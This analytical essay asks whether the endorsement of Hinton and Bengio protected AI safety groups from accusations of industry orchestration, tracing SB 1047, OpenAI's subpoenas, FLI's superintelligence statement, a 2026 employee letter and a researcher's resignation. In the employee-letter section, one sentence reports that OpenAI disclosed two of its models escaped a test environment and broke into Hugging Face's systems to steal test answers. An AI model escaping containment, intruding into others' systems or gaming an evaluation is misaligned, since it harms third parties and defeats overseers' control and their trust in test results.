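| Critic | Treatment of Hinton and Bengio in 2023 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ng | Said he respected both men, then accused large companies | Spared |
| Wong | Wrote that Bengio seemed to believe in the danger earnestly | Spared |
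| LeCun | Said both were helping corporate lobbyists without meaning to | Spared, but blamed for the effect |
| Andreessen | Named neither in his essay, called inventors sincere, then suggested vanity and a cult | Partly extended |
| Whittaker | Accused Hinton of a "redemption tour", and believers in general of a quasi-religious ideology | Extended |
| Gebru | Criticized Hinton's silence when she lost her job | Unclear |

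Gebru is hard to place because she criticized Hinton by name for his conduct at Google, but aimed her argument about ideology at a movement. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who had signed the extinction statement, is also hard to place. *AI Risks* (2023), an essay on his website Schneier on Security, describes the public debate as a battle between "deeply divided factions", some of them seeking business revenue. It puts Hinton and Bengio in the faction worried about safety and treats them as sincere.

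None of the six critics dropped the charge. Ng came closest in June, when his regard for the signatories persuaded him to listen to their argument, but by October he was accusing companies of creating fear. This count is biased, though, because it includes only critics who made the charge publicly despite the scientists' involvement. If a journalist had considered writing that CAIS was a front for the industry but decided against it after seeing Hinton's name, there would be no article to count.

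Friendship may explain some of the restraint. Ng and LeCun had known Hinton for years, and both posted photographs with him that week. LeCun's photograph also included Bengio, and its caption was about people who disagree on important things and remain good friends. Whittaker, who had fought Google's management and seen no help from Hinton, was much harsher. But friendship doesn't explain all of the restraint, because Wong had no such friendship with Bengio and still spared him.

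News reports sometimes blurred these distinctions. Ng accused large companies, but Business Insider listed Hinton and Bengio, along with Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, among those who had promoted the view he was attacking. When LeCun said that sceptics of AI wanted "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety", Gizmodo presented it as an attack on people like Hinton. A reader of these reports could easily have concluded that Ng and LeCun thought Hinton was dishonest.

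Endorsements from scientists whom critics did not attack had a further disadvantage for the organizations. In both Andreessen's and LeCun's accounts, lobbyists benefit from scientists because the scientists are honest, so a more trusted scientist gives them better cover. Anyone who reasoned this way could accept everything Hinton said about his motives and become more suspicious of a statement that listed his name first and Altman's three places below.

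## Whether the scientists' names protected the groups in later disputes

The pause letter and the extinction statement had no legal force, so companies and officials who disliked them could ignore them. From 2024, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) backed proposals that would have bound companies by law, with support from Hinton and Bengio. These proposals gave opponents something to lose and more reason to say that the groups had hidden motives. Such a dispute can show whether the scientists' names protected the groups, but only if somebody accused the groups of orchestration and there is evidence of how those accusers treated the scientists.

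### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of CAIS. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that brings a bill to a legislator and campaigns for it, so CAIS had a more direct part in this dispute than in any debate about its one-sentence statement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers of advanced AI models to have a way to turn off the models they controlled and to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm.

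On 7 August Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom and the leaders of the legislature. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that it had no licensing regime. Bengio had asked the US Senate for a licensing regime a year earlier, so he was supporting a weaker measure than he wanted. TIME reported the letter as an exclusive, and it also appeared on a website promoting the bill. The opinion was the professors' own, but it reached the public much as a campaign's press release would.

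A week later, Bengio defended the bill in Fortune against Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who opposed it. In *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, Bengio (2024) expressed "enormous respect" for her research and called the bill a "light touch". When the state Assembly passed the bill, Senator Wiener's office told reporters that the two most cited AI researchers of all time supported it.

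The opponents' letters to officials are mostly about how the bill would work. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, published one from a coalition that said it came from across the ideological spectrum. That letter, *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), acknowledges that the bill's supporters adopted amendments "in good faith" but objects that the bill regulates the development of models instead of their misuse.

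The senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives wrote to Wiener on the same day as the four professors. In her letter, released by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she said she rarely gave her views on state bills but felt obliged to because this one had moved so quickly. In a second letter twelve days later, also released by the committee's Democrats, she welcomed a round of amendments but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

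These letters are weak evidence that opponents trusted CAIS, because people asking a governor for a veto have good reason to be polite and discuss only the text of the bill, whatever they may say about its sponsors elsewhere.

Ng and other critics said in 2023 that big AI companies were spreading fear of extinction to get rules that would hurt their competitors. Yet OpenAI opposed the California bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). A company can want regulation in general and dislike a particular law, but OpenAI's opposition makes it hard to argue that CAIS was working for OpenAI.

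Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that he took his responsibility to regulate the industry seriously. The Hill reported that he objected mainly to the bill covering only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He disagreed about where the danger lay, and someone who accepted much of what Hinton and Bengio said could have made the same argument.

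Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI as thezvi, criticized the veto, pointing out that the bill mostly required companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. Senator Wiener replied in a statement that the companies' voluntary promises were unenforceable, and that Newsom had faulted the bill both for doing too little and for going too far.

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced an advisory panel that included Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, according to the unsigned website California Compute. He could therefore turn down Hinton and Bengio and still have eminent scientists on his side. LeCun's dissent had given sceptics the same option in 2023.

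The official letters and the governor's stated reasons dealt with other matters, so the California dispute can't show whether critics dropped the orchestration charge, spared the scientists or extended the charge to them. The two scientists' support was not enough to win the governor's approval for the bill. Their August letter also can't explain the bill's early success, since the state Senate had passed it 32 to 1 in May.

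### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI pursued a version of the orchestration charge through the courts. Elon Musk was suing to stop it from restructuring as a for-profit business, and OpenAI used the lawsuit to demand documents from its critics. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits had received subpoenas (legal orders to hand over evidence) and regarded them as intimidation.

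OpenAI asked about the groups' donors and for all their communications that mentioned Musk, Meta or Mark Zuckerberg, according to the digest site Particle News. Gizmodo wrote that OpenAI's leaders seemed to believe in a conspiracy backed by Musk and Zuckerberg. But Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, had sided with Musk early in the case, and that the company was looking for conflicts of interest or ties to competitors, The Decoder reported.

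Particle News reported that six of the seven groups had no part in the lawsuit. The seventh had filed a brief supporting Musk's side but denied any contact with him. Encode, the San Francisco Foundation and a watchdog group called the Midas Project all said they had received no money from Musk. Some groups said they had lost insurance cover because of the subpoenas. A few OpenAI employees publicly criticized the tactic.

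OpenAI's accusation resembled the earlier one about donors, except that the suspected funders were rival billionaires rather than philanthropists. Unlike a columnist, OpenAI could subpoena the records that would settle the question. But a subpoena is evidence only of a company's suspicion, and the groups' denials don't prove the suspicion wrong.

The subpoenas do not show whether scientists' names gave any protection. Testing that would require comparing how OpenAI treated scientists who opposed the restructuring with how it treated the nonprofits, and the press reports concern the nonprofits. Even if OpenAI left every scientist alone, it may have done so because it had no legal use for their records. A professor who has signed a letter probably has very few records that might matter in court, unlike a group that has filed a brief and raised money.

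In April 2026, OpenAI's Kwon asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk himself for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). The request fits the idea that OpenAI cared about the nonprofits mainly as possible allies of a competitor.

### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

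On 22 October 2025, a week after the NBC report, FLI published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that the work could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. Scientists lent their names to the statement, and under its terms they would also have a say in when the ban ended.

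FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which is dated later than the launch, names Bengio and Hinton first among the initial signatories. It then lists the broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and several entrepreneurs and actors. The Center for AI Safety recommended FLI's statement to its readers and mentioned that "the two most cited scientists of all time" had signed. Wiener's office had claimed only that they were the most cited in AI.

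More of the headlines credited scientists this time. None of the 13 headlines on the extinction statement had named Hinton. In 2025 he was in three of the following:

- SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025)
- BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*
- Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025)
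- AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025)
- The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*

Hinton had won a Nobel Prize in the meantime, which probably helped. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were also no longer among the signatories. The Future of Life Institute listed Emad Mostaque and Peng Zhang as the statement's AI company executives. Altman's name was not on the list, so editors who wanted a famous one could choose a scientist or a prince.

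News coverage still identified the organizer despite the scientists' names. AFP described FLI as an organization that "campaigns against the dangers of AI". SiliconANGLE reported that FLI co-founder Jaan Tallinn had been an early investor in DeepMind, now part of Google DeepMind. The Decoder identified FLI by its 2023 letter in a headline, and BetaKit wrote that Hinton and Bengio had signed "yet another open letter". These last two remarks suggest fatigue more than suspicion.

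FLI called the text a prohibition in its own headline, but Russell, who also signed, wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", The Daily Beast reported. He described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures. This disagreement suggests that FLI did not tell its signatories what to think.

Nobody quoted in this coverage accuses FLI of orchestrating the alarm for someone else's benefit, so the coverage again can't show that a critic dropped the charge. If FLI had an easier time than in 2023, the breadth of the list is as good an explanation as the scientists' names. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice are hard to portray as members of one faction, let alone as agents of the AI industry. The demand may also have helped, because a ban on superintelligence would stop the leading companies from building what they say they want to build.

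### A letter from company staff

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published their own statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" that development, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

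The letter came just after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported on the letter the day after its release and described widespread alarm inside the companies.

Hinton and Bengio could not sign the 2026 letter because it was for company employees, but chief scientists from OpenAI and Meta did, along with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Two years earlier, when staff at AI companies published a letter supporting SB 1047, Axios picked out Hinton's name from the list. In a second report, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Axios observed that the companies' own founders and chief scientists were beginning to champion a cause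 once led by sceptics and academics.

The letter's opening page presents it as a statement from employees, but it is less clear who organized it. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape its language. A few days later, Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that OpenAI researchers had helped. If they did so on their own initiative, the letter was still a staff effort, but if the company asked them to, it was partly the company's. In 2023 critics had to guess whether companies were involved in the extinction statement, whereas Altman volunteered that OpenAI had helped with this letter.

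Readers can compare the number of signatures with the number of people who could have signed, which was impossible for the open letters of 2023. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi reproduced a count from the evening of the release, based on LinkedIn staff numbers.

| Company | Signatures | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
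| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

About 96% of these employees had not signed, although many may not yet have heard of the letter, and the number of signatures kept rising. Anthropic's chief executive had signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, so employees of either company who signed were agreeing with their employer. People who worry about AI may also be more likely to join Anthropic. Either way, a signature from an Anthropic employee is weaker evidence than it would be if the company had opposed the letter.

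*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the day of release, shows 267 anonymous signatories out of 1,134. Some employees evidently still saw a risk in signing by name, or just wanted privacy.

The charge of orchestration came up within days. O'Callahan (2026), who had signed the letter, complained in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* of people who were "determined to assign ulterior motives", such as regulatory capture or promoting a product. He answered that he knew some of the other signatories and believed they were sincere. He suspected that the accusation was partly a way to avoid a frightening conclusion. His word is better evidence than a stranger's guess, but it covers only the signatories he knows, and a company could still benefit from the letter even if they were sincere.

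Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, also vouched for the signatories, telling Fortune that agreement among such bitter rivals was a warning people should heed. He had little reason to flatter OpenAI's staff, because the company had subpoenaed his organization the year before. However, his group campaigns on AI safety and would have welcomed the message.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticized the letter from the other side, calling it "softpedaling". He objected to its opening promise of a better future, given how many experts see a real chance of catastrophe. thezvi thought the vagueness was deliberate and sensible because it brought in more signatures. The vagueness also limits what the letter can show. Employees may believe the danger is greater than the text suggests, but they signed something their companies were happy to endorse.

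### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, as quoted by Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not be deciding on their own whether to build self-improving AI.

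Coxon's departure fits the story people told about Hinton better than Hinton's own departure did. Hinton was 75, retired on good terms and praised Google the same day. Coxon was 27 and accused both of his employers by name. Unlike Hinton, he had no Turing Award, and few people outside the field had probably heard of him before that Tuesday. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reported that his posts still drew millions of views. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) covered the story the next day. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026) ran a headline saying the resignation had propelled AI risk "into the Public Eye".

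One resignation from a large workforce is weaker evidence of danger than it looks, however sincere it is. Suppose AI is not dangerous, but each of a company's 5,000 employees has a 1 in 1,000 chance in a given year of becoming alarmed enough to quit with a public warning. The chance that at least one does so that year is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%. If AI were dangerous and each employee's chance were five times higher, at least one warning would still be almost certain. The number of such resignations would be more informative, since on these invented figures it would average 5 a year in the first case and 25 in the second. This problem is much smaller for Hinton, because the field had only a few founders who could have raised the alarm.

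State of AI's trade commentary *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* made a similar point without the arithmetic. It described the safety resignation as a genre with its own conventions, and Coxon's case, taken alone, as a familiar story.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI do what people intend) at Anthropic, gave a less familiar reply. He wrote that Coxon was correct, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve the problem for superintelligence. Critics can dismiss his estimate as the kind of warning that makes a product sound powerful. His remark about the missing plan is much harder to explain as advertising, because he was admitting that the company did not know how to make its future products safe while it was preparing to sell shares to the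 public.

Within a week, several chief executives were calling for AI development to slow down. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* linked this to the resignation. The order of events is consistent with that, but Anthropic had already called in June for a coordinated way to pause, and the Hugging Face incident had shaken OpenAI in July. Coxon may have affected when the executives spoke more than what they thought. The same article reports that China called the proposals a "Cold War tactic", another version of the orchestration charge in which the beneficiary is a country.

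Employees have therefore taken over part of the role Hinton had in 2023. They know about unreleased systems that he and Bengio cannot see, and the press treats their warnings as news. But they are less independent than he was. Those who stay have salaries and shares that depend on their employers, and those who leave, as Coxon did, can no longer see new systems from the inside. None of this shows how far the public believes them, since people can view a post millions of times without accepting what it says.

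### Sacks and Amodei

The executives' calls for a slowdown immediately drew accusations of orchestration. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, asked in September why companies that wanted to slow down needed the government's permission. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks wanted liability for harmful products, rather than a system of official approvals, to discipline the companies. Bolt (2026) sided with Sacks in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, published in the conservative outlet Townhall.

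The companies have an answer to Sacks's question. A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, even if all of them would be safer slowing down together. An agreement among competitors to slow down can also break competition law, a problem one OpenAI employee raised when he signed the July letter. Neither point shows that Amodei's preferred rules are the right ones.

Constantin reported that Sacks also told Anthropic and OpenAI to stop asking for anything in return for slowing down. That comes close to accusing them of regulatory capture, since it implies that they were using a slowdown to get rules they wanted. More than 500 of Amodei's employees signed the July letter with him, but their names did not protect him. A suspicious listener would hardly count them as outsiders, since they work for him.

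Critics who wanted more regulation distrusted Amodei too. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump foolish for saying that no regulation was needed, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responded to a September essay in which Amodei proposed a three-part plan for regulating the industry. Karpf granted that Amodei's concern was genuine, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to sell shares.

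In his newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. He also objected to Amodei's comparison of outside monitors with bank regulators, because regulators can impose serious penalties and the monitors could not. In 2023 Andreessen had sorted people into sincere "Baptists" and "bootleggers" who profit. Amodei, as Karpf describes him, fits both categories, so proving his sincerity would not answer the criticism.

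Amodei has a doctorate in biophysics and spent years as an AI researcher, and CAIS had labelled him a scientist on its 2023 list. His expertise did not protect him from critics who focused on what his company stood to gain, which suggests that people who suspect regulatory capture care more about independence than credentials.

### Why opponents chose these targets

Hinton and Bengio mostly escaped attack in these disputes, and their lack of a direct part in the outcome may explain this better than their reputations do. The people whom opponents did attack were more directly involved. Amodei ran a company and was proposing how to regulate its industry. Encode had taken a side in a lawsuit. The opponents of SB 1047 directed their letters at the bill itself because they needed to stop it. Hinton and Bengio had written or signed letters, and arguing with them would have drawn more attention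 to what they said.

The accusation also seems to have depended on who supported a proposal. When a company leader proposed rules, critics suspected a commercial motive. When nonprofits opposed a company, that company suspected its rivals of backing them. Neither accusation depended on whether famous scientists agreed. These five disputes are too few to establish a pattern, and several lack a clear accusation or a scientist for comparison.

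A fair test would compare people with similar money and influence but different scientific standing. Bengio's case may soon come close to this. In 2023 he had signed statements, but he now leads LawZero, which has money from FLI, NVIDIA and two governments. If opponents spared him out of respect, they will probably continue to, but if they spared him because he had no budget to question and no direct stake in policy, they will probably start treating him more like Amodei.
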